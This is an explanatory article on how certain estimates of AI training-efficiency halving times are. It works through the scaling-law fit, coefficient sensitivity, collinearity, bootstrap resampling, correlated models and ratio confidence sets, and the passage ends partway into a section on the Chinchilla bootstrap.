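# How certain are estimates of AI efficiency halving times? Confidence intervals and the choice of statistical model

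## What a halving time measures

The halving time of AI training is how long it takes for the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance to fall by half. It measures how fast training methods improve, rather than how fast computers improve or how much developers spend on them. With a halving time of one year, a result that takes a million units of computation today takes half a million next year and a quarter of a million the year after.

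The best-known estimate for language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The preprint reported a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. The version for the NeurIPS conference the same year used nearly the same data and kept the 8-month estimate, but gave a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of about three in the preprint and about eleven in the conference version. The difference would normally be even larger at the same confidence level, because a 90% interval is usually narrower than a 95% interval from the same results.

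### Compute, loss and efficiency

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it contains a large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on a large body of text until the predictions improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens it is roughly

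C ≈ 6ND.

About two of the six operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction. The other four or so are used to calculate how to change the parameter. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

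In this literature, performance usually means skill at predicting unseen text. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p over all tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better for both. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its loss is ln 20, or about 3.0, and its perplexity is 20, the same as for a random guess among 20 equally likely tokens. Ho and colleagues chose perplexity partly because many papers report it. It also converts directly into loss, which equations called scaling laws predict from model size and amount of training data.

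More compute lowers the loss, but slowly. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), where C is compute, so doubling the compute reduces the loss by only about 3%. Inverting this relationship to find how much compute a given loss corresponds to magnifies small errors. A loss that is 1% too high corresponds to a shortfall of about 20% in compute. Much of the difficulty in estimating halving times comes from this magnification.

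A better network design, or a better way to choose the training text, can make the same loss reachable with less compute. If the old method needed 10^22 FLOP and the new one needs 10^21, the efficiency gain is tenfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date, so 10^21 FLOP used with the new method counts as 10^22 FLOP of effective compute. The halving time is also the time effective compute takes to double when training compute stays fixed.

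On a graph of performance against compute, the improvement shifts the whole curve to the left. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this assumes the old and new curves are parallel. If a method helps large models more than small ones, the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured, so no single factor describes it.

Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out improvements made after pre-training, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason in steps. Their method also cannot separate better algorithms from better training data, so "algorithmic progress", the usual name for what they measure, is a little too narrow.

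### From months to yearly factors

Some authors report halving times and others report yearly factors or growth rates. All three carry the same information. If T is the halving time in years, the efficiency growth rate is

g = ln 2 / T,

and the compute needed for fixed performance shrinks each year by a factor of e^g, which is the same as 2^(1/T). A halving time of 8 months fits into a year one and a half times, and 2^1.5 is about 2.8. The ends of the two published intervals convert in the same way:

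| Halving time | Growth rate per year | Efficiency gain in one year | Efficiency gain in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.16 | 64× | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| 5 months | 1.66 | 5.3× | 3.2 million× |
| 8 months | 1.04 | 2.8× | 12,000× |
| 14 months | 0.59 | 1.8× | 210× |
| 22 months | 0.38 | 1.5× | 30× |

Halving times in months can be misleading because a difference of a few months matters much more when the halving time is short. Shortening it from 22 to 14 months raises the yearly efficiency gain from 1.5× to 1.8×, while shortening it from 5 to 2 months raises the gain from 5.3× to 64×. Epoch AI restates the later estimate as about 3× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 64×, which looks much less reassuring than "2 to 22 months".

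Compounding makes the differences larger still. Over one year, the two ends of the 5-to-14-month interval differ by a factor of about 3. Over nine years, a 14-month halving time gives a gain of about 210× and a 5-month one gives about 3.2 million×, a difference of about 15,000 times. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their own estimate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 and get a gain of about 22,000×, equivalent to a halving time of roughly 7.5 months. They warn against taking this figure at face value. Their data contain no gain of that size, or even of 10,000×, though this is unsurprising because early researchers are unlikely to have trained models on such large amounts of compute. They are also sceptical of the fastest rates in their intervals. A 2-month halving time would multiply efficiency by 18 quadrillion over nine years.

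The width of the confidence interval also matters for short-term forecasts. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Efficiency gains multiply this growth, so effective compute at the frontier would grow about 14-fold a year with an 8-month halving time, about 7-fold with 22 months, and 320-fold with 2 months.

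The forecast in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. It models whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in hardware or human staff. Its efficiency input is based mainly on the decline in the compute needed to run models, pooled with three estimates from training. The central growth rate is 0.92 a year (a halving time of about 9 months), with a range from 0.42 (about 20 months) to 2.02 (about 4 months). The acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulated cases. It never occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, and it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the efficiency growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove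 24%.

### The models behind the 8-month estimate

Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency gains from existing results, rather than by training old and new designs side by side at several sizes. They collected data on over 400 language models, mostly from around 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. Their analysis requires each model's perplexity on a test text, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had all four.

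The perplexities come from three benchmarks that researchers have used for years, which makes it possible to compare a model from 2013 with one from 2022. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 both consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text.

Some of the selection was deliberate. Ho and colleagues excluded models that look up text in an external store while predicting, models that learned from a larger "teacher" model, and a few other types, because they expected size, data and loss to be related differently in these models. When a paper presented ten or more models, they took only some, preferring those with the lowest perplexity. In the main analysis they also used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more. Models from one paper tend to resemble each other,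 so counting them all as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is.

The data include few models from before 2017, and they span a change in model design. Ho and colleagues count 103 transformers, the design introduced in 2017 that modern language models use, and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one token at a time. Most of the models are small by current standards. Among those with known training compute, around 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and today's largest training runs use ten thousand times the upper figure. Applying the 8-month halving time to current frontier models is therefore an extrapolation, whatever its confidence interval.

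Models also grew during the same years that methods improved, and a larger collection would not necessarily separate the two effects. A 2022 model that beats a 2016 model usually has more parameters, more data and newer methods, so only a statistical model can estimate how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues do this with a scaling law that includes the publication date.

### What a 95% confidence interval claims

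If researchers had published a somewhat different set of AI models, the same calculation would have given a somewhat different halving time. A conventional confidence interval describes this sampling uncertainty. If analysts could repeatedly draw new data and compute a 95% interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this is a property of a long series of intervals from valid statistical models. A 95% interval of 5 to 14 months therefore does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true halving time lies in that range.

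A confidence interval's guarantee holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Greenland and colleagues include assumptions about how the data were collected and how the analysts chose which results to present. For a halving time, the assumptions also include the form of the scaling law and that efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate.

A specification is one complete set of decisions about the equation, the variables, the data and the fitting method. Specification uncertainty is doubt about those decisions. Two careful analysts could take the same 231 models, choose different but defensible specifications, and get halving times of, say, 6 and 12 months. Each estimate could have a narrow interval that excludes the other, because the intervals don't account for specification uncertainty.

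Researchers disagree about whether a published interval should include such doubt. The National Academies appendix *Models, Uncertainty, and Confidence Intervals* describes two options for policy analysis. An analyst can build uncertainty about model structure into the interval, or can let the interval cover only sampling error and report the effect of other choices in a separate sensitivity analysis. Young and Holsteen (2017), in *Model Uncertainty and Robustness*, favour showing the preferred estimate within the whole distribution of estimates from plausible alternatives, which lets readers see whether it is typical or sits at one edge.

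Bias is an error that pushes an estimate in one direction and remains as the sample grows. Suppose researchers gradually adopted ways of computing perplexity that give the same model a better score. Scores would improve over the years with no change in the models, and a fit that uses publication date to detect progress would count the improvement as efficiency. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since their estimates imply that a year of progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, more than they think changes in evaluation could plausibly produce. But if there were such a drift, ten times as many models would only narrow the interval around the same wrong number. Other equations might not reveal it either, because they would all use the same scores.

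The headline interval of 5 to 14 months describes sampling variation within a single preferred specification. The other headline interval, 2 to 22 months, pools results from many specifications after some corrections to the data. Neither interval accounts for a bias that all the specifications share.

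## Calculating a halving time from a fitted scaling law

Ho and colleagues calculate the halving time from four fitted numbers. Two describe how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow, and two describe how quickly it falls with publication date among models of the same size. The calculation divides these small, uncertain numbers by each other, so modest errors in the fit become large errors in the halving time.

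### Adding progress to a scaling law

The starting point is a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.03, for example, doubling the data reduces the third term by only about 2%, because 2^(−0.03) is about 0.98.

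This law describes models trained with one set of methods. To include progress, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. A model published t years after some reference date performs as if it had N × e^(g_N t) parameters and D × e^(g_D t) tokens, but used the methods of the reference date. The growth rates g_N and g_D stay constant over the whole period, and all models with the same publication date are equally efficient. Putting these effective quantities into the law gives

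L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year t) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year t).

Here α_param and β_data are the exponents α and β, renamed. The new coefficients α_year and β_year are time trends that measure how fast each term falls per year when N and D stay the same.

The time trends describe a fall in loss, while the halving time concerns a fall in compute. The exponents convert one into the other. Effective parameters enter the equation raised to the power α_param, so α_year equals α_param × g_N, and β_year equals β_data × g_D in the same way. Dividing each trend by its exponent therefore recovers the growth rates:

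g_N = α_year/α_param and g_D = β_year/β_data.

A developer who waits a year can multiply N by e^(−g_N) and D by e^(−g_D) and still get the same loss. Training compute is about 6ND, so it changes by both factors and the two rates add up. The efficiency growth rate and the halving time are

g = α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data

T = ln 2 / g.

E, A and B do not appear in the result, but they affect it indirectly, because different values would change which exponents and trends fit best. In their preferred model, Ho and colleagues set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. They fit A and B separately for each of the three benchmarks, but use the same exponents and trends for all three.

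### A worked example

For the preferred model, the conference version of the paper gives α_year = −0.001, α_param = 0.083, β_year = 0.038 and β_data = 0.030. The calculation is

g = −0.001/0.083 + 0.038/0.030 ≈ −0.01 + 1.27 ≈ 1.25 per year

T = 0.693/1.25 ≈ 0.55 years, or about 6.6 months.

The estimate of α_year is statistically indistinguishable from zero (its standard error is 0.021), so its negative sign is not good evidence that models used their parameters slightly less efficiently each year. Nearly all the progress in this fit comes from the data term. With the amount of data fixed, a year of progress lowers that term by about 3.7%. Doubling the data lowers it by about 2.1%, so matching a year of progress would take about 1.8 doublings, or 3.5 times as much data.

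Ho and colleagues report a halving time of 6.1 months for this model instead of 6.6. They refit the equation to many random resamples of the data, calculate a halving time from each fit and take the median, which can differ from the halving time given by a single set of coefficients. Rounding in the published coefficients could also account for about 0.2 months of the gap. The paper's headline figure of about 8 months is closer to its median across several equations, 7.5 months.

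### How errors in the coefficients become errors in months

The table below shows what happens when one coefficient moves to the ends of its published 90% interval and the other three stay at their fitted values.

| Coefficient | Fitted value | 90% interval | Halving time at lower end | Halving time at upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β_data | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.050 | 4.4 months | 11.1 months |
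| β_year | 0.038 | 0.017 to 0.082 | 15.0 months | 3.1 months |
| α_year | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.017 | 9.4 months | 5.7 months |
| α_param | 0.083 | 0.058 to 0.102 | 6.7 months | 6.6 months |

Changing β_data alone moves the halving time from 4.4 to 11.1 months, or from a 6.6-fold to a 2.1-fold efficiency gain per year. These ranges show how sensitive the formula is, but they are not confidence intervals for the halving time, because the coefficients actually vary together. Changing α_param makes almost no difference here, but only because the trend it divides is close to zero.

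The growth rate is so sensitive to β_data because calculating it involves dividing by β_data, which is small. An error of 0.01 would hardly matter in an exponent of 0.5, but it is a third of an exponent of 0.03. β_data is also hard to estimate precisely because different values predict similar losses. On WikiText-103, the fitted data term is about 2.2 for the smallest dataset at the reference date. Ten times as much data would lower the loss by 0.10 if β_data were 0.020, by 0.15 if it were 0.030 and by 0.24 if it were 0.050. Ho and colleagues note that differences in text preprocessing can change perplexity by about 10%, or about 0.1 in loss. Averaging over many models reduces this noise, but with some 200 models of many different designs, a wide range of exponents remains plausible.

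The two versions of the paper provide a real example. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues reported α_year = 0.004, α_param = 0.068, β_year = 0.036 and β_data = 0.040, which give a halving time of about 8.7 months. They then corrected some errors in the data, and the coefficients in the conference version give 6.6 months. Almost all of this change comes from β_data. Changing β_data alone from 0.040 to 0.030 in the preprint's coefficients also gives 6.6 months. The time trend in the data term, β_year, only moved from 0.036 to 0.038, so the estimated progress in loss was nearly the same, but it was equivalent to a larger increase in data.

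A larger disagreement about the exponent could change the halving time much more. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that experiments which vary the amount of data while keeping the training method fixed put β_data at around 0.37, about nine times the preprint's value. Dividing the same time trend by 0.37 would turn a halving time of months into one of about seven years. This is too crude to use as an alternative estimate, because fitting the model with a different exponent would also change the time trend. Whitfill treats the factor of nine as a first pass and notes that the results could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of their data may explain the gap, since most of their models used amounts of training compute at which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

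Better measurements of loss would not solve this problem on their own. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Using these figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. To get a halving time from either number, an analyst would still need to know how much of the fall came from larger models and datasets, and what exponent to use for the rest.

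### Separating progress from growth in scale

Models grew during the same years that methods improved, so the effects of publication date and scale are hard to separate, a problem called collinearity. It affects halving times especially badly because it creates errors in both the trend and the exponent.

A simplified version of the equation shows why. Whitfill assumes an effectively unlimited number of parameters and no irreducible loss, which leaves only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

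ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year t,

and the efficiency growth rate is β_year/β. Suppose that every new dataset were exactly three times as large as those of the year before. ln D would then rise by about 1.1 each year, and ln L would fall by 1.1β + β_year. The losses would reveal this total but not how to divide it between the two parts. With β = 0.030 and β_year = 0.038, the total is about 0.071 per year, and other pairs of values would produce exactly the same losses:

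| β | β_year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.049 | 3.4 months |
| 0.030 | 0.038 | 6.6 months |
| 0.050 | 0.016 | 26 months |

The three values of β_data are the same as before, but the halving times now differ by a factor of almost eight. Attributing more of the improvement to data growth raises β and lowers β_year, and both changes lengthen the halving time.

The actual data are more informative than this example because researchers publish models of very different sizes in the same year. The models in the dataset span more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute and more than five in the ratio of tokens to parameters. Comparing large and small models of a similar age helps to estimate the exponents, and comparing old and new models of a similar size helps to estimate the trends. But few early models were large, so comparisons between models of similar size published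 many years apart are rare. Ho and colleagues list this overlap between better algorithms and larger scale as a limitation of their study.

A second form of collinearity partly helps the halving-time estimate. The two time trends, α_year and β_year, both multiply the same publication date. If one trend is steeper and the other is shallower, the parameter and data terms change in opposite directions and the total loss stays nearly the same, so many different pairs of trends fit almost equally well. When Ho and colleagues refit the equation to resampled data, the estimates of the two trends are negatively correlated.

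As a result, the combined effect can be estimated more precisely than either part. In the preprint, the 95% intervals ran from −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and from −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year. Both include zero, yet the interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version shows a weaker form of the same pattern. Dividing the ends of the 90% interval for β_year by the fitted exponent of 0.030 gives data-efficiency growth of 0.57 to 2.7 per year. The 90% interval for the halving time, 3.3 to 11.3 months, corresponds to total efficiency growth of 0.74 to 2.5 per year. This range is slightly narrower, even though it also includes the uncertainty in the exponents and in the parameter trend.

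The evidence that nearly all progress came from data efficiency is therefore much weaker than the evidence that compute efficiency improved. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, recalls that small changes to the optimization setup sometimes reversed the split, so that most gains came from parameter efficiency instead. The overall estimate for compute was much more stable. The optimizer searches for the coefficients with the smallest prediction errors. When many combinations of coefficients have nearly the same error, a small change to the search can lead to a very different combination.

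The fitting method may also make an uneven split more likely. Ho and colleagues use L1 regularization, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. When either of two coefficients could account for the same pattern, this penalty often leaves one of them near zero. This may partly explain why α_year came out at −0.001.

Ho and colleagues plot the values of the two trends from 1,000 resamples to show how they offset each other. The sum α_year + β_year is above zero in 94.9% of the resamples. This percentage can differ from the share of resamples in which efficiency improved, because the efficiency growth rate divides each trend by its exponent before adding them. With the fitted exponents, a given change in β_year affects the growth rate almost three times as much as the same change in α_year.

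Either condition can therefore hold without the other. With α_year = −0.030 and β_year = 0.025, the sum is slightly negative, but efficiency grows by 0.47 per year and the halving time is about 18 months. With α_year = 0.030 and β_year = −0.015, the sum is positive, but efficiency falls by 0.14 per year. The exponents also differ between resamples, so the share of resamples with a positive growth rate can't be determined from the plot alone and could be above or below 94.9%.

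### The optimal-scaling check

Ho and colleagues also calculate the halving time in a second way. Their formula adds up improvements in parameter and data efficiency without asking whether developers divide their compute well between parameters and data. A given budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data, and one combination gives the lowest predicted loss. The second calculation uses this best combination:

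1. Choose a compute budget C and find the values of N and D that give the lowest predicted loss while keeping 6ND equal to C.
2. Do the same for a budget of 2C, and record the new, lower loss.
3. Return to the first model and calculate how many years of progress would reduce its loss to the same level.

The last step gives the halving time. In the conference version, it has a median of 6.1 months and a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, the same as the formula gives. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues found 8.6 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.5, compared with 8.4 months and 4.5 to 14.3 from the formula.

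This agreement sounds reassuring, but it follows almost automatically from the equation. Let P be the parameter term and Q the data term at the best combination of N and D. Increasing ln N by a small amount x lowers the loss by α_param × P × x, and increasing ln D by x lowers it by β_data × Q × x. At the best combination these two reductions must be equal, since otherwise moving some compute from one use to the other would lower the loss further. Therefore

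α_param × P = β_data × Q = k,

where k is simply a name for the shared value. A small increase x in the logarithm of compute lowers the loss by kx. Meanwhile, t years of progress lower it by approximately

(α_year × P + β_year × Q) × t = k × (α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data) × t = kgt.

Setting the two reductions equal gives t = x/g. Doubling compute means x = ln 2, so t = ln 2/g, which is the original formula.

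The derivation is approximate because it treats a doubling of compute as a small change. It would be exact if the calculation also chose new values of N and D after the methods improved, instead of keeping the old ones. With the conference version's coefficients, the two approaches differ by only about 0.02 months, or less than a day. The preprint's larger gap of 0.2 months probably comes from random resampling or the numerical search.

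The check shows that the formula gives a sensible answer when developers divide their compute optimally, and it could expose some programming mistakes. But it is very weak evidence that the halving time is right, because both calculations use the same four coefficients. If β_data were too low, both would give the same misleadingly short halving time. A stronger test would need different data, a different equation or a different way of estimating the coefficients. The numerical method is more useful when the scaling exponents change over time, because the simple formula no longer applies and the gain from a year of progress depends on how much compute a developer starts with.

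## Putting a bootstrap interval around the estimate

Ho and colleagues estimate sampling variation with the bootstrap. They make many slightly different datasets by sampling from the original one and repeat the calculation on each. The intervals for their preferred model come from 100 repetitions.

### Resampling and refitting

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw models at random from the dataset until the new dataset is as large as the original. Every model stays available after each draw, so it can appear several times or not at all. Statisticians call this sampling with replacement.
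2. Fit the equation to the new dataset, which gives new values for all the coefficients.
3. Calculate the halving time from the two time trends and the two scaling exponents.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. Sort the resulting halving times and read off percentiles. For a 90% interval, these are the 5th and the 95th.

On average, a resample leaves out about 37% of the models, because the chance that a given model is never picked in n draws from n models is (1 − 1/n)^n, or roughly 1/e. If the estimated halving time depends heavily on a few models, such as the rare large ones from the early years, it will differ a lot between resamples with and without them, and the interval will be wide.

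Each halving time comes from four coefficients fitted to the same resample, so the bootstrap preserves the correlations between their errors, such as the negative one between the two time trends. Combining the extremes of four separate intervals would ignore these correlations.

The bootstrap varies only which models are in the dataset and how many times each one is counted. Every refit uses the same equation, the same definition of training data and the same recorded perplexities, including any bias in them. Ho and colleagues chose their preferred equation after comparing many alternatives on the full dataset, and the bootstrap interval doesn't include the uncertainty in that choice.

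### How many resamples are enough

With 100 resamples, only two or three of the halving times lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the position of each end depends on a handful of random draws. The conference version of the paper gives the lower end for the preferred model as 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 months in another, with the same median and upper end. This may be a misprint or a different rule for interpolating between draws, but a second run of 100 resamples could easily produce a gap of that size. The gap is equivalent to the difference between a 32-fold and a 25-fold efficiency gain per year.

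The error that comes from using a limited number of random draws is called Monte Carlo error. Its size, as a percentile, depends only on the number of draws. The last column of this table shows where the reported lower end would fall, nine times out of ten, if an analyst could compare it with the result of unlimited resampling:

| Resamples | Draws below the 2.5th percentile | Percentile that the reported end actually marks |
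|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 or 3 | 0.8 to 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 2.1 to 2.9 |

The first row assumes the analyst reports the third-smallest of the 100 halving times. For the preferred model, the 2.5th percentile is 2.4 months and the 5th percentile is 3.3 months, so an error of a few percentile points can move the lower end of the interval by about a month. The median is much more stable because many draws lie close to it.

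Extra resamples need only computing time. They locate the ends of the interval more precisely but do not make it systematically narrower, since the number of language models stays the same. Ho and colleagues ran 1,000 resamples for their plot of the two time trends.

### Several models from one paper

Drawing models one at a time ignores how similar models from the same paper tend to be. They usually share training data, code and evaluation methods, so if one has a lower loss than the equation predicts, the others probably do too. In an extreme case, the paper on OPT, a family of language models from Meta, contributed 14 models to the original data collection.

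The main analysis reduces this problem by including at most three models per paper. As a check, Ho and colleagues also fit a version that keeps all the models and estimates the correlation ρ between residuals from the same paper, where residuals are the differences between observed and predicted losses. This version assumes that residuals from different papers are uncorrelated. The estimate of ρ is about 0.45.

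A correlation matrix records these assumptions in a grid with one row and one column per model. Suppose that paper A contributes two models and paper B contributes one:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each model has a correlation of 1 with itself. When the models are sorted by paper, all the non-zero correlations form square blocks along the diagonal, one block per paper.

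The matrix changes how much the fit penalizes errors. Suppose the equation predicts losses that are 0.1 too low for both A1 and A2. An ordinary least-squares fit adds the squared errors and gets a penalty of 0.020. With residuals r₁ and r₂, the correlated version uses

(r₁² + r₂² − 2ρr₁r₂)/(1 − ρ²),

which gives about 0.014. The two errors count as roughly 1.4 errors, because a single cause, such as an unusual way of processing the test text, could explain both. If one prediction is 0.1 too low and the other 0.1 too high, the penalty rises to 0.036, since a shared cause can't explain errors in opposite directions.

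The same reasoning shows how much information a paper adds. For estimating an average, m models with correlation ρ give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.45, three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent models and the 14 OPT models to about 2.0, so keeping only three loses little information about the average. But the three still give less information than three independent models would, so the main interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

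The limit of three may do more harm to estimates of scaling exponents. When a paper trains small and large models with the same methods, any shared error cancels out in a comparison between them. These comparisons are some of the best evidence on how loss changes with size, and the limit removes many of them.

The correlated version gives a median halving time of 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9 months. For this bootstrap, Ho and colleagues group the models by paper. They describe the result as consistent with their main estimate of 6.1 months and 3.3 to 11.3 months. The intervals do overlap, and both are about 8 months wide. As growth rates, however, they look quite different:

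| Version | 90% interval in months | Growth rate per year | Efficiency gain in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most three models per paper | 3.3 to 11.3 | 0.74 to 2.5 | 2.1× to 12× |
| All models, with correlation | 1.5 to 9.9 | 0.84 to 5.5 | 2.3× to 256× |

In growth rates, the correlated interval is more than two and a half times as wide, and the standard errors of α_year and α_param are about three times as large as in the main fit. The correlation is strong enough that 14 models carry about as much information as two independent ones, although Ho and colleagues conclude from the value of ρ that it is "not very strong".

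The correlation explains only part of the change in the interval, because this version also restores the models that the main analysis left out. Its estimate of β_data is also lower (0.020 instead of 0.030), which by itself shortens the halving time. In the preprint, the medians were closer, at 8.1 months with correlation and 8.4 months without. The 95% interval was again wider with correlation, at 2.9 to 13.8 months compared with 4.5 to 14.3 months without.

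### Why some intervals include negative months

In some resamples, newer models may appear less efficient than older ones. The growth rate is then negative, and so is the halving time. A halving time of −83 months means that the compute needed for fixed performance doubles every 83 months.

Sorting such results in months puts them in the wrong order. Four possible draws show the problem:

| Growth rate per year | Halving time | Meaning |
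|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.5 months | Fast progress |
| 0.5 | 16.6 months | Moderate progress |
| 0.1 | 83 months | Very slow progress |
| −0.1 | −83 months | Very slow regress |

The last two draws have almost the same growth rate, but their halving times are at opposite ends of the range. Sorting the halving times from lowest to highest gives −83, 5.5, 16.6 and 83 months, which puts the draw that shows regress next to the one that shows the fastest progress. This happens because the halving time grows without limit as the growth rate falls towards zero, then jumps to a large negative number once the growth rate drops below zero.

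This explains two strange intervals from Ho and colleagues, who refit their preferred model to non-transformers alone, roughly half the data. In the preprint, the median halving time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. In the conference version, the 90% interval was −11.7 to 8.0 months. With one of the conference paper's alternative measures of training data, the interval also has a negative lower end, for the same reason.

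Taken literally, the preprint's interval includes a halving time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, but excludes one of 50 months. The halving times it excludes correspond to growth rates between about −0.27 and 0.24 per year. These rates are the closest to no progress, and a noisy estimate like this one gives little reason to exclude them. The conference interval likewise excludes growth rates between about −0.71 and 1.04, so it rules out moderate progress but includes rapid regress.

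The published ends imply that at least 2.5% of the preprint's draws and 5% of the conference version's draws were negative. If Ho and colleagues had taken percentiles of the growth rates instead, both intervals would have included zero. This agrees with their conclusion in the preprint that the result is "no longer statistically significant". The upper end of each growth-rate interval can't be recovered from the published numbers, because it depends on the shortest positive halving times, which are in the middle of the sorted list of halving times.

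A few negative draws can distort an interval even when both of its ends are positive. Suppose 2 out of 100 draws show efficiency getting worse. Their halving times are negative, so they rank below the fastest progress, although they belong above the slowest. Moving them there would raise both ends of the interval, so leaving them at the bottom makes progress look too fast. The preferred model's interval has a lower end of 2.4 months, so at most two or three of its 100 draws were negative, and there may have been none.

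Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1930s, when Edgar Fieller worked out confidence intervals for the ratio of two averages. His method, known as Fieller's theorem, tests whether the numerator minus r times the denominator could plausibly be zero for each possible ratio r. This difference has an ordinary standard error, so the test works even when the denominator is close to zero. The confidence set contains every ratio that passes.

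*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) describes three forms the set can take. If the denominator is clearly different from zero, the set is a finite interval. If the denominator could be zero but the numerator could not, the set consists of two pieces that extend to infinity in opposite directions, with a gap between them. If both could be zero at once, the set can include every number.

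For the halving time, ln 2/g, the numerator is fixed, so the test reduces to whether a growth rate lies inside its own interval. A growth-rate interval of 0.74 to 2.5 converts into halving times of 3.3 to 11.3 months. An interval of −0.2 to 1.0 converts into two separate ranges, one of halving times of 8.3 months or longer and one of compute requirements that double every 42 months or more slowly. It also includes a growth rate of zero, which means no progress. Efficiency might therefore have doubled as often as every 8.3 months, or it might not have improved.

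Percentiles should therefore come from the growth rates, with only the ends of the interval converted into months. When every draw is positive, this gives essentially the same interval as sorting the months directly, with the ends in reverse order. When some draws are negative, sorting by growth rate keeps slow progress next to slow regress. Sorting the months directly always gives an interval with two finite ends, which can't show that zero growth is possible. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that any method restricted to finite intervals for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount.

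Averages of halving times are also unreliable. A single draw with a growth rate of 0.001 per year has a halving time of 693 years, which would dominate the average of 100 draws. Ho and colleagues report medians, which avoid this problem as long as few draws are negative.

Converting growth rates does not remove every difficulty with ratios, because calculating g already requires dividing by the scaling exponents. In the preferred model, β_data is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.010, so it is reasonably far from zero. In the version with correlated models, the estimate is 0.020 and the standard error is 0.041, even though the 90% interval is only 0.011 to 0.034. A few resamples must have produced extreme exponents, and the growth rates calculated from them are not very reliable.

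### Comparing 90% and 95% intervals

The preferred model's interval also depends on the confidence level. At 90%, the interval is 3.3 to 11.3 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of 2.1× to 12× per year. At 95%, it is 2.4 to 14.8 months, or gains of 1.8× to 32× per year.

The 95% interval for the halving time widened from 4.5–14.3 months in the preprint to 2.4–14.8 months in the conference version. The upper end hardly changed, while the lower end nearly halved. Comparing the two versions' main results is misleading because the conference version gives a 90% interval, 3.3–11.3 months, which looks slightly narrower than the preprint's 95% interval and suggests a shorter halving time.

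No formula reliably converts between 90% and 95% intervals. If growth rates followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval would be about 19% wider than a 90% one. For the preferred model it is 63% wider, and most of the difference is at the fast end. The distribution seems to have a long tail of very high growth rates, which is what dividing by a small, uncertain exponent would produce. Monte Carlo error may also explain part of the difference, since the 90% interval leaves out only about five draws at each end.

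### A bootstrap that was far too narrow

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Chinchilla scaling law, shows how a bootstrap can go badly wrong. The researchers trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training data. They described the best model size as proportional to C^a, where C is compute. If a is 0.5, model size and data should grow equally fast.

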